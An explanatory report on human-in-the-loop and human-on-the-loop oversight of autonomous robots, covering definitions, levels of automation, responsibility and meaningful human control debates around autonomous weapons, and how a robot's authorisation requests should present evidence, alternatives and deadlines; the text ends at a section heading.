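# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of autonomous robots: when people must authorise or intervene, and what the machine must show them

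## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop are two ways of dividing a decision between a person and an autonomous robot, a machine that senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out with little or no human steering. With a human in the loop, the robot cannot take the action until a person contributes something, usually approval. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by default, but a person can stop, change or override what it does. Human-out-of-the-loop means that nobody can approve or stop the action while it is under way. Engineers, armed forces, lawyers and campaigners all use these terms, but not always with the same meanings.

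A robot can take the same action with a person in, on or out of the loop. Suppose a robot that patrols a chemical plant detects gas escaping near a valve. Closing the valve would stop the leak but also halt a production line. A human-in-the-loop robot sends the control room a proposal to close the valve and waits for an answer. A human-on-the-loop robot displays a notice that the valve will close in thirty seconds unless the operator presses a stop button. A human-out-of-the-loop robot closes the valve a fraction of a second after detecting the gas, and the operator finds out later.

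The quickest way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the operator is away, the in-the-loop robot waits for approval, leaving the valve open and the gas escaping. The other two robots close the valve, but the operator could have objected in time to stop only the on-the-loop robot. The same test exposes misleading labels, such as a box marked "Approve" that counts down from ten and then proceeds anyway, which gives the operator only a veto. Neither default is safe in itself, since waiting does harm if the leak is real and so does closing the valve if the sensor is faulty.

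A robot's default action is what it does when nobody answers. An approver is a person whose permission the robot needs before it acts, while a supervisor is a person who may veto an action. This report uses "overseer" for either. The supervisor's veto window starts when the supervisor could first learn of an action and ends when nobody can stop it any more.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, turned the same idea into two causal definitions. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution. They call such a person a "gate". A person is on the loop if the process produces its decision whenever nobody outside it interferes, but the person could intervene to prevent, change or override that decision. They call this person a "switch".

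Possible runs matter because you can't tell from a single incident whether the robot needed a person's approval to act or would have acted unless a person stopped it. A supervisor who presses stop is a necessary cause of what follows, just as an approver would be. An investigator who learns that an operator pressed a button at 14:02 still has to work out what the robot would have done at 14:03 if the operator hadn't pressed it.

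Requiring a person's approval guarantees very little about the quality of the decision. Someone who clicks "approve" on every request is in the loop by this definition, but Baum and Laux deny that this counts as oversight. They use "human oversight" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean supervision by someone who is prepared and actually able to monitor and intervene, and they read Article 14 of the EU AI Act the same way. They conclude that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than a perfunctory approver. Their argument is mostly conceptual, though they cite experiments by Green and Chen, who found that algorithmic risk scores can worsen decisions even when a person formally makes them. Writers on meaningful human control start from a similar complaint about people who are present but powerless. Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to relevant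 human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands them.

### Supervising during, after and before the action

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of supervision by whether it takes place during, after or before the robot's operation. In synchronous supervision, a person monitors the operation live, and only in this mode can they intervene to stop a particular action as it happens. In asynchronous supervision, a person reviews logs, perhaps daily or weekly, and then adjusts parameters or orders retraining, which affects only later decisions. In anticipatory supervision, a person sets the limits of permissible action before the robot operates and does not watch it work.

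Anticipatory supervision closely resembles ordinary design, so Baum and Laux set three conditions to keep engineers from counting as supervisors merely because they chose a parameter. The system must already be in service, the limits must be meant for one specific setting, and the person must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits accordingly. They put most weight on the last condition, because a limit that nobody can revise in the light of experience is just a design choice.

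Older research on supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to a machine and then monitors it, already described the job as spread over time in this way. *Human control of AI systems* lists five steps: planning the task, teaching or programming the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. Live supervision in Baum and Laux's sense covers only monitoring and intervening, so a supervisor who does nothing else relies on someone else's planning and teaching.

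Baum and Laux use a car as their example. The car needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It picks routes around traffic by itself and the driver can override them, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver has no meaningful role while it happens. But if the driver can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes or the distance at which they trigger, that counts as anticipatory supervision.

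The labels therefore describe individual decisions, and calling a whole vehicle "human-in-the-loop" gives a buyer almost no information. The braking case also shows that two labels can accurately describe the same driver at once. While the brakes are engaging, the driver is out of the loop because nobody can stop them. Baum and Laux would still place the driver on the loop, in the anticipatory mode, because of a setting chosen last week. A manufacturer that uses only the more flattering on-the-loop label leaves out the fact that the driver can't intervene once braking starts, which the driver would want to know.

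A person who holds several roles at once may lack the distance to judge the process, because it depends on their input and they are therefore part of it. Baum and Laux suggest having a separate person review patterns across many decisions, or building the system to reveal any disagreement between the operator's judgement and an independent benchmark. They do not think either measure removes the tension between taking part in the process and judging it.

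### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers had been distinguishing degrees of automation for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater machines. Full autonomy was not feasible for that work, so they described a range of arrangements between manual control and complete automation. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the aim was to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

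Most later writers reproduce a condensed version of the scale. The descriptions below follow the version reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). The last column applies the test of silence to each level.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
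| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The computer acts |
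| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The computer acts |

The line between being in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. From level 7 upwards, the person has no veto, although someone who is told about one action may be able to correct the next.

The condensed version changed level 6. In the 1978 version, as Johnson and colleagues show, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The later version allows "a restricted time to veto". Both put a person on the loop, but the later wording doesn't guarantee the supervisor enough time, and a designer could meet it with a veto window of half a second. The 1978 table broke each level into functions such as getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Johnson and colleagues noticed that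 it had no function for stopping the action, which is the supervisor's only job at level 6.

They also objected more broadly that the scale seems to rank a computer that only fetches options below one that selects among them, even though the first may hold most of the power if it filters the options and the person has no other way of learning what they were. A person approving a robot's plan is in that position when the robot shows one plan and not the alternatives. They also pointed out that Sheridan and Verplank wrote the scale for "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough, which agrees with the lesson of Baum and Laux's car. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

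In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered part of this criticism in advance by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* applies the ten-point scale to farm robots at the decision and action stages. A level 4 robot proposes an action and the farmer can choose another, while a level 6 robot gives the farmer a limited time to object. The plant robot's operator has a narrower part in the task as a whole. The robot takes the gas readings, locates the leak and turns the valve without help. The operator acts only at the decision stage, and knows only what the robot reports about the leak from the first two stages.

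### Where the terms came from and where they conflict

*Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces "in the loop" to control engineering, where a loop is a cycle of measuring and adjusting, and the term did not originally concern authority. Its first clear published use was in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. The early papers dealt with problems such as aiming missiles, and treated the human as a component whose variable behaviour was hard to put into equations. Two engineers writing in 1954 wanted the operator's task to be no more complex than that of a simple amplifier. Monitoring for safety was a separate job. "Man out of the loop" was already a catchphrase by 1963, when Joseph Shea of the Apollo programme discussed it. The earliest use of "human on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found dates from 2000 and concerns devices for touching virtual museum objects, which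 did not involve supervision.

The supervisory sense became established in military planning. In a plan for unmanned aircraft covering 2009 to 2047, the U.S. Air Force predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions and able to override the system or change its autonomy instantly. It also forecast that by 2047 machines could observe, orient, decide and act in micro- or nanoseconds. These predictions are hard to reconcile, because no one can veto a decision that takes a microsecond. At those speeds, a person could only set limits beforehand or stop the mission afterwards.

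*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gave the three-way split its best-known form. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons can do both with no human input. Human Rights Watch also counts an on-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous" if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop.

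Robotics uses the terms similarly. Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, describes an in-the-loop robot as one that works for a while, then halts and waits for a command, and an on-the-loop robot as one that completes the task unless a supervisor vetoes it. He adds that an on-the-loop robot can be fully autonomous if the supervisor lets it run. He does not settle whether a supervisor who has decided not to intervene is still on the loop. By the causal definitions, the supervisor is still on the loop as long as the stop button works and there is time to press it.

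Other usages conflict more seriously:

- The US weapons directive uses "autonomous weapon system" for a class that includes human-supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. A weapon can therefore be "autonomous" in the Pentagon's vocabulary and still have a person on the loop.
- In machine learning, "human in the loop" often means a worker who labels training data. Baum and Laux note that computer scientists also apply it to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, which is a switch and no gate at all.
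- The expert group behind the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defined in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of a system. On-the-loop, for the group, meant monitoring the system's operation and intervening in its design cycle. It added "human in command", for someone who oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and how to use it.

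The European definitions cause the most trouble because they sound so much like the others. A system that runs on its own unless somebody interrupts it lets people intervene in every cycle, so the expert group could call it in-the-loop, while Baum and Laux would call it on-the-loop. Under the group's definition, a person on the loop need not be able to halt an action in progress. The Spanish government portal datos.gob.es (2026) was still presenting the European terms in May 2026, so the confusion is unlikely to end soon. Anyone reading a claim that a robot has a human in the loop should ask which decision the claim covers and what the robot does if the human does not respond.

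### Machine ethics and observability

Machine ethics is the study and building of machines whose choices are constrained or guided by moral rules or reasoning. The plant robot might have a rule against closing any valve that feeds air to a room with people in it, or a procedure that weighs the danger of the gas against that of a sudden shutdown. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, count the ability to reason about actions within a specified moral framework among the technical parts of responsible design. Most designs would need both machine ethics and human oversight, though the two are sometimes presented as rivals. Somebody has to write and revise the rules, which can itself be anticipatory supervision. A rule can also require the robot to ask the operator if it cannot establish whether the room is empty.

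Observability is the degree to which an overseer can learn a system's state, intentions, reasons and limits from what the system shows. Without it, both kinds of overseer have only nominal authority. An approver who sees a valve number and two buttons can do little more than guess, and Methnani and colleagues say a supervisor needs to stay aware of the machine's status and surroundings to intervene. The way a machine presents information also affects how independently a person can judge. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who can weigh a computer's risk score against separate knowledge of the case, with a surgeon who views the tissue through a computer-generated overlay. The surgeon could not form the same judgement without the system, and so has less to check it against.

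A machine can show its status, intention, reasons and uncertainty, and showing one does not reveal the others. Status is the condition of the machine and its task: where the robot is, whether its radio link is working, how far a valve has turned. Intention is what it will do next. A robot can report its position and battery level accurately without warning that it is about to close the valve. Its reasons are why it chose that action, such as a gas reading together with the sound of a leak. Uncertainty is how far its estimates might be wrong, including whether it has confused this valve with the one next to it. According to Johnson and colleagues, a person depends on the computer for the proposed action, the reasoning behind it and a confidence level at the moment of approval, and for status and progress reports after the action starts.

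A record is the stored trace of what the machine sensed, what it did and which person answered. Methnani and colleagues treat this traceability as a form of transparency, because investigators need it to test a system and to find out who was responsible. The record has to include people's actions as well as the robot's. Even a perfect record, though, doesn't help a supervisor who has ten seconds left in the veto window.

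## Why some robot decisions are reserved for people

Making a robot wait for approval takes time and somebody's attention, and harm such as a gas leak can continue during the wait. People usually give one of four reasons for reserving a decision anyway: someone must be answerable for the result, the person affected deserves a human judgement, people notice morally relevant facts that rules leave out, or a second check catches the machine's mistakes. Writers often treat these reasons as one, but they support different arrangements. Only some require approval before the robot acts. For the others, it is enough that a person can step in, or that someone who understood the robot set its limits beforehand. Most of the examples involve weapons, where the debate began, but the arguments apply to any robot that can hurt people.

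### Someone must be answerable

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap", from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, for cases where a robot does harm and nobody can fairly take responsibility for it. *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) describes how a gap could arise after an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The commander, the people overseeing the weapon, the manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the design could each say that their part was small and the machine's behaviour unpredictable. A criminal court might not find the intent, knowledge or recklessness it would need to convict any of them.

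Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a case in which nobody means to misuse an autonomous weapon, but no one person both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The programmers know exactly what it cannot do, but assume that commanders will allow for that. The commanders accept responsibility for using it, but have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do.

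Miller (2025) doubts that there is a moral gap. Leaders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are responsible for the harm it does, and designers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller treats this as joint action, as when a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study the drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. Institutional responsibility may be missing, but it depends on the duties attached to each job, so an army can supply it by changing those duties. This answer works well for people who knew the risk but less well for the undertrained commanders, because whether they should have known depends on what anyone had told them.

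A person can be answerable for a robot's action without approving it at the time, but they must have understood what the robot could do and accepted responsibility in advance for letting it act. Approving an action doesn't necessarily make someone answerable, because an approver who could not have known better may be blamed undeservedly. The answerable person needs to see the robot's known limits before it goes into use, and to know which outcomes they will have to answer for. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a surgeon could rebut blame for a robot's error by showing that she carried out her duties of control. To show this, she would need a record of what the robot showed her.

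### The person affected deserves a human judgement

Some critics hold that decisions about a person's life, body or property belong to people as a matter of human dignity. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's account of the argument, someone facing an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the humanity they share with whoever is on the other side. On this view, even a machine that picked only lawful targets would wrong the people it killed. Miller offers a reason, which is that a machine cannot respond to moral considerations as moral considerations. It can only follow measurable stand-ins, such as an instruction to shoot at two-legged figures that carry weapons and wear light blue, provided no other two-legged figures are close by.

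One difficulty for the dignity argument is that ordinary weapons don't let their targets appeal to a person either. People under artillery fire cannot plead with the gunner, who may never have seen them. Either long-range artillery also violates dignity, which is a much larger claim, or a human judgement made earlier can be enough. The argument is more convincing when the decision is about someone's individual situation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss in connection with courts, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows exceptions, it preserves a right to human intervention and to contest the result. Methnani and colleagues report that when Apple Card applicants suspected an algorithm of giving women lower credit limits, staff could tell them only that the algorithm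 had made the decision. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination, but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals.

A rejected applicant can still get a hearing afterwards, but someone a robot has shot cannot. On this reasoning, a person must approve a decision in advance if its harm is irreversible, but can review it later if it isn't. A supervisor's silence doesn't count as approval, because someone who watched forty cases and stopped none may not have judged any of them. The approver has to see what the individual is doing, who is near him, and anything that speaks in his favour, because an approver who sees only the words "hostile, 94%" is judging a label rather than a person.

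### People notice what the rules leave out

In what philosophers call "naked soldier" cases, a soldier hesitates to shoot an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine, even though the laws of war permit it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, use these cases to show what a targeting system could miss while classifying its target correctly, without arguing that the shot would be wrong. They argue that a person can notice something they were not looking for and stop, whereas no designer can list in advance everything that might matter. They connect the ability to notice such things with Aristotle's practical wisdom, a trained capacity to see what a situation calls for without working it out from rules.

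Wood and Rebera go further and argue that AI systems cannot have this capacity, because if anyone could write it down, engineers would probably have built it in already. That argument is weak for machines that learn from examples, since nobody writes down what they learn. It also claims more than the case for human judgement needs, since it is enough that this robot, on this task, cannot detect the relevant fact. A more serious weakness is that the paper is philosophical and does not measure how often real operators notice such things.

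Either an approver or a supervisor can supply this judgement if there is time. Approval has the practical advantage of making somebody look before the robot acts, whereas a supervisor must notice the odd detail unprompted. Both need to see the scene, including details the machine did not use. A control-room operator who sees only a gas reading and a valve number cannot notice the coats outside the pump room that suggest a maintenance crew may be inside.

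### A second look catches mistakes

Wood and Rebera also give an example of a person catching a machine's error. A security service uses an opaque system, one whose workings its users, and perhaps its developers, cannot follow. The system flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and no harm follows. If the same software controlled a weapon that fires by itself, the mistake could kill someone. Machines can also make errors that no person would. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite experiments in which changing a few pixels, a difference invisible to people, led a neural network to relabel a school bus as an ostrich, and in which a slightly altered model of a turtle was classified as a rifle.

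This reason depends entirely on results, and becomes a reason to remove the person if the machine and the person together make more mistakes than the machine alone. The person's check helps only when their errors differ from the machine's, which is unlikely if they see the case only through the machine, as the surgeon with the overlay does. Wood (2026) thinks the order also matters, because a recommendation that comes first is likely to frame everything the person thinks afterwards.

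A person must approve an action beforehand if the robot would finish it before anyone could spot a mistake, but the power to intervene is enough if someone could notice the mistake in time to stop the robot. In both cases the overseer needs the evidence behind the machine's label, such as the footage, and preferably a source of information the machine did not use.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who wanted the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. It became popular before anyone had defined exactly what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based a definition on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia of open spaces keeps them from crossing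 the street to rescue a stranger fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act and adapt both requirements to it.

They call the first condition tracking. Besides the relevant people's moral reasons, the system must respond to the facts on which those reasons depend. For the facts, they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose the question is whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if:

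- it would register children if they were there, and
- it would not register children if they were not there.

Both conditions cover situations that have not happened, so a good past record does not show that they are met. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking can also depend on what the overseer knows. A fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high tracks the fuel only for a crew that knows about the error.

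The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having started to drink. Control can therefore be exercised well before the event. A pilot, for example, should check before a flight that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make such checks possible, which gives observability a moral basis as well as a practical one.

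Neither condition requires a person to be in the loop, and a person who approves actions by reflex may meet neither. An action can also be wrong even when it is under meaningful human control. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of the weapon, and is guilty partly because of that control. The definition doesn't specify whose reasons count, so two people can accept it and still disagree about whether a self-driving car should follow only the written traffic rules or also local driving customs.

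Wood objects to tracking with the example of an office thermostat, which its owner controls because it does what the owner set it to do. If a visiting colleague could fall ill in a cold room, the owner has a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. Wood says that the thermostat was still under control and the owner forgot. He adds that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons. The two sides may be describing different systems, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the operators and the interface as part of the system that has to track. An owner who remembers the colleague and turns the dial supplies the response that the thermostat cannot. If the owner forgets, tracking fails, but Wood is still right that the owner is to blame.

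### The case for acting without live oversight

Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that selects and attacks targets with nobody able to stop it, because they can limit it beforehand. The hardware sets some limits. A drone with a single grenade cannot bring down a tower block, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The deployer chooses the place and time, can program the weapon to switch itself off after an hour, and decides which sensors must agree before it fires. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. If it hits a tractor anyway, the commander took that risk knowingly, like a soldier who throws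 a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from.

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people write the rules that a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. On this view, people need to be in only the policy loop. Requiring them in the firing loop too would rule out some anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades. It would also imply that anti-tank mines and fire-and-forget missiles are inherently wrong, which Wood thinks they clearly are not.

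Wood next distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out a plan that a person has thought through, from "will-offloading" systems, which lead the person to stop thinking. His main example of the second kind is software that recommends targets. An analyst who defers to its list has no meaningful control, even though every strike needs the analyst's consent. By this account, the commander of the anti-tank weapon has more control than the analyst, despite being out of the loop.

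Wood's conditions are that the deployers act in good faith and know the system well, that the mission has narrow limits of place and time, and that the weapon does not keep learning in the field. He says he is not necessarily arguing in favour of such weapons, only that lack of control is the wrong objection to them.

Miller concludes the opposite and would prohibit weapons that nobody can override. He finds it hard to see why anyone would design such a weapon when they could add an override. An override may fail if the weapon travels beyond its operator's radio range, but that is no reason to leave it out. A later paper by Wood and Rebera raises a more damaging objection to Wood's argument. The users of an opaque system may not know what mistakes it could make, and so may be unable to choose limits that would prevent them. The commander could plan around tractors only because somebody had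 already discovered that weakness. Wood's argument therefore deals well with answerability, but much less well with unforeseen facts and undiscovered errors.

The other argument for removing people is that machines could do less harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2009 that autonomous weapons could aim more accurately than soldiers and, with no need to protect themselves, could be slower to fire. Fewer people would then die in each battle. The same reasoning applies to any machine that protects people better than a human operator does, for instance by reducing road deaths, and it may create a duty to replace the operator. Insisting on a human decision would then mean accepting extra deaths, and the people who died would have had a claim to dignity too.

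Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this covers only deaths on the battlefield. Autonomous weapons might also reach terrorists and oppressive governments, set off an arms race, make wars easier to start and speed up fighting beyond human reactions. These risks are forecasts, as was Arkin's premise, and Arkin himself listed "daunting problems" that engineers would have to solve first. For any particular robot, the useful comparison is between the machine alone and the machine with a person who has the time and information to correct it. If the machine alone does less harm, the value of a second look no longer justifies requiring human approval, and anyone who still wants it has to explain why human judgement is worth the extra harm.

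### Judgement runs out

Requiring people to approve everything uses up their judgement, even when nobody is in a hurry. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that fatigue, stress and overload can deplete, and that novices use up faster than veterans. Their default is not to use opaque systems. A commander should hand work to one only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before the critical decisions arrive, and only after looking for a transparent system or a subordinate to do the work instead. In their example, a commander watching an enemy mobilise can handle the present threats, but not a second front as well. If a second front opens, she might let a system launch interceptors by itself when preset triggers occur, and keep the other decisions for herself.

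Wood and Rebera consider two objections. The first is that some commanders lack the self-knowledge to decide when to delegate, and Wood and Rebera say superiors should take that decision away from them. The second is that using the machines may erode people's skills. They answer the second objection by saying that delegation should stay exceptional. They picture judgement as a meter that runs down from 100 to 0, so someone who delegated a task and finishes the day well above 0 delegated unnecessarily. They admit that they have no sure remedy if people always delegate the same task first.

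Each request for approval uses some of the approver's judgement, so a robot that asks about trivial actions leaves less for the serious ones. But the meter is hard to accept as a guide, because nobody can read it, tiredness may impair the judgement a commander would use to estimate it, and a commander who plans to finish near 0 has nothing left for a surprise.

Methnani and colleagues would use variable autonomy, in which control can shift as circumstances change, to any point between full remote control by a person and full autonomy. Designers must decide what can change during operation, such as the robot's permissions, its share of the tasks or its access to information. They must also decide whether only the person or also the robot can make the change, and what triggers it. For example, the plant robot might ask for approval during a normal shift, but proceed unless vetoed within thirty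 seconds while the operator is managing an evacuation.

Methnani and colleagues argue that shifting control between a person and a machine supports meaningful human control, because designers must first spell out who is responsible for what. A person taking over needs to know what has happened, why, and where to direct their attention, in a form they can absorb at once. They must also be available and authorised, and the robot's design cannot assume that they will answer. The proposal is conceptual and its worked example is the Apple Card, so it gives no evidence that robot operators can manage such changes. Shifting control also creates a new kind of mistake. An operator who thinks the robot is still waiting for approval will expect it to hold back if they say nothing, when it will now proceed unless they object.

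### When approval is worth the delay

Four features make a decision a good candidate for human approval. The harm may be irreversible, so that no later review can repair it. The decision may depend on a value judgement about which reasonable people would disagree, such as how much danger to bystanders a military gain can justify. The person at risk may not have consented. A patient has usually agreed to an operation, but someone who lives beside a chemical plant has not agreed to its risks. Or the decision may depend on facts that the approver can sense but the machine cannot, although an operator who sees the plant only through the robot's sensors may have no such facts to add.

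For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini want a stricter default than human approval of a proposed target. A person would either select the target or choose among several that a program suggests. Weapons that propose a single target for approval, or that a person only supervises, would need an internationally agreed exception. Their example of an acceptable exception is defence against incoming missiles. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose a simpler rule for AI in general, in which machines make low-risk decisions, people supervise moderate-risk ones, and people make high-risk ones themselves. A rule based on risk alone doesn't account for how quickly a decision is needed. In missile defence the risk is very high, but a person may not have time to decide.

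Miller examines this conflict through three cases where a human-on-the-loop weapon might be permissible. In the easiest, people have enough time and information to override each attack. In the second, too many aircraft attack at once for anyone to judge them individually. A commander can still stop the weapon at the outset or during the fight, and no civilians are nearby, but the machine might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's. In the hardest, there is a single attacker with civilians close to it. Someone should make an informed judgement before the weapon fires, but there is no time, and letting the attacker through would kill far more civilians. Miller regards the second and third cases as dilemmas whose answer may vary with the setting. In the third, somebody could physically press the stop button but would have no good basis for doing so. This is very close to the out-of-the-loop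 weapon he wants to prohibit, and Human Rights Watch would probably count it as one.

The plant robot can face the same conflict. If gas is drifting towards a furnace, an explosion would be irreversible and would hurt neighbours who never agreed to the risk. Those are reasons to ask for approval before acting, but here they are also reasons not to wait for it. Managers can make the value judgement in advance by deciding how much lost production they will accept to stop a leak. The robot can take a reversible step at once, such as slowing the flow, and ask before it closes a valve that might cut off somebody's air. Nobody can know in advance whether anyone will be in the pump room that night. If the robot cannot sense it and the operator cannot find out in time, asking for approval only adds delay.

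## How authorisation works and what a request must show

An authorisation request is a message in which a robot proposes an action and gives its reasons. The robot then waits for an answer. The request is one step in a longer procedure, and approval can fail at any of the other steps. Suppose a robot with a mechanical arm is searching a building after an earthquake. Its microphones pick up tapping beside a concrete slab, and its planning software calculates that lifting the slab would open a way in. But the slab may be holding up rubble that would fall on whoever is tapping. The leader of the rescue team, who is outside, has to decide whether the robot should lift it.

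### From proposal to action

Before the search begins, someone has to decide which actions need consent. Here, the robot needs consent to move any heavy object within two metres of a possible survivor. The rule includes possible survivors because a rule limited to people the robot had detected would not protect the ones it had missed. A robot can instead calculate whether a request is worth the delay, but a fixed rule is easier to check.

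When the rule requires authorisation for a planned lift, the robot enters a safe state, where it stays while it waits for an answer. Holding still is safe only if the arm has not yet taken the slab's weight. Once the arm is carrying the slab, letting go could crush someone and holding on drains the battery, so the robot should request authorisation before it touches the slab.

The robot's ethical constraints then remove the options that nobody should approve, such as dragging the slab across the gap the tapping comes from. Removing them before the robot asks stops a hurried leader from authorising one by mistake. The request should still mention the removed options, because a rule may fit the situation badly and because the leader might otherwise think the robot had overlooked them.

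The leader can approve the lift, refuse it, amend it or ask for more information. If she refuses, she needs to say whether she means this lift or any lift of that slab, or the robot may propose a slightly smaller lift a minute later. An amendment is a new proposal, so if she wants the slab raised from the other side, the robot has to recheck its constraints, recalculate stability, and ask again if the result is worse than she assumed. If she asks a question, the robot stays in its safe state while the time limit keeps running. It does the same if she doesn't respond, but it can also alert a deputy.

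An approval needs a scope and an expiry. The leader's approval might cover one lift of the slab by its north edge, to a height of 15 cm, within the next ten minutes. An event such as an aftershock can also end the approval. Without these limits, a "yes" given at two o'clock could still authorise a lift at four, when a crew may be working underneath.

Just before lifting, the robot checks that the facts behind the approval are still true: the slab has not moved, the tapping comes from the same place and nobody has walked in. It can do this reliably only if the request listed those facts. If one of them has changed, the approval lapses and the robot sends a new request pointing out the change. The check can't cover everything, because the lift produces new facts. If the slab is much heavier than estimated, the robot should stop and, if it can, hold the slab in place.

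### What the request contains

A bare message might read "Survivor detected. Lift slab 14?" above two buttons. The leader would probably approve, since all she has learned is that somebody is trapped. The table shows a fuller request for the same lift, sent at 14:00.

| Item | What the robot sends | Why the leader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Raise the north edge of slab 14 by 15 cm and hold it. Takes 5 minutes. | She cannot limit an action she knows only as "lift" |
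| Evidence about who or what is affected | Tapping in groups of three at 13:52 and 13:58, from just east of the slab. Recording and picture attached. | She may recognise a human signal, or a loose pipe |
| Rule relied on | Consent needed within two metres of a possible survivor. Dragging the slab is forbidden because it would cross the gap. | She can judge whether the rules fit this case |
| Alternatives | Drill a hole and look with a camera first: 25 minutes. Wait for a crew with props: 90 minutes. Do nothing. | She can choose something better than the proposal |
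| Uncertainty | 70% likely to be a person. The robot cannot see what the slab supports. | She knows what might be wrong and what to find out |
| Expected harm | Lifting: about a 1 in 10 chance that rubble falls on the person. Waiting: rising water reaches the gap at about 15:00. | She can compare the risk of acting with the risk of not acting |
| Time left | Answer by 14:20 to keep the drilling option. With no answer, the arm stays off the slab. | She knows how long she can spend checking |

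With this information, the leader would probably choose to drill. The greatest danger comes from not knowing what the slab supports, and a camera could show that by 14:45, leaving ten minutes to decide again and five to lift before the water arrives. The bare message left out this option. It also presented a 70% estimate as fact and gave her no sign that the tapping might be a pipe.

Designers might easily leave the option of doing nothing out of a request, because it is not a robot action. Without it, an approver tends to compare the danger of the lift with no danger at all, rather than with the danger of the rising water. If there were no water, the same 1 in 10 risk would be a good reason to wait for the crew.

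The request should also show the leader where each number comes from, because a 1 in 10 estimate from a stability model that nobody has checked on collapsed buildings deserves less trust than a measured water level. A long request takes time to read, so it helps to put the decision and the deadline at the top, with the recording and picture one tap away. But Wood warns about recommendations that come first, so the robot might do better to show the evidence before it marks the option it recommends.

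### Arkin's governor and responsibility adviser

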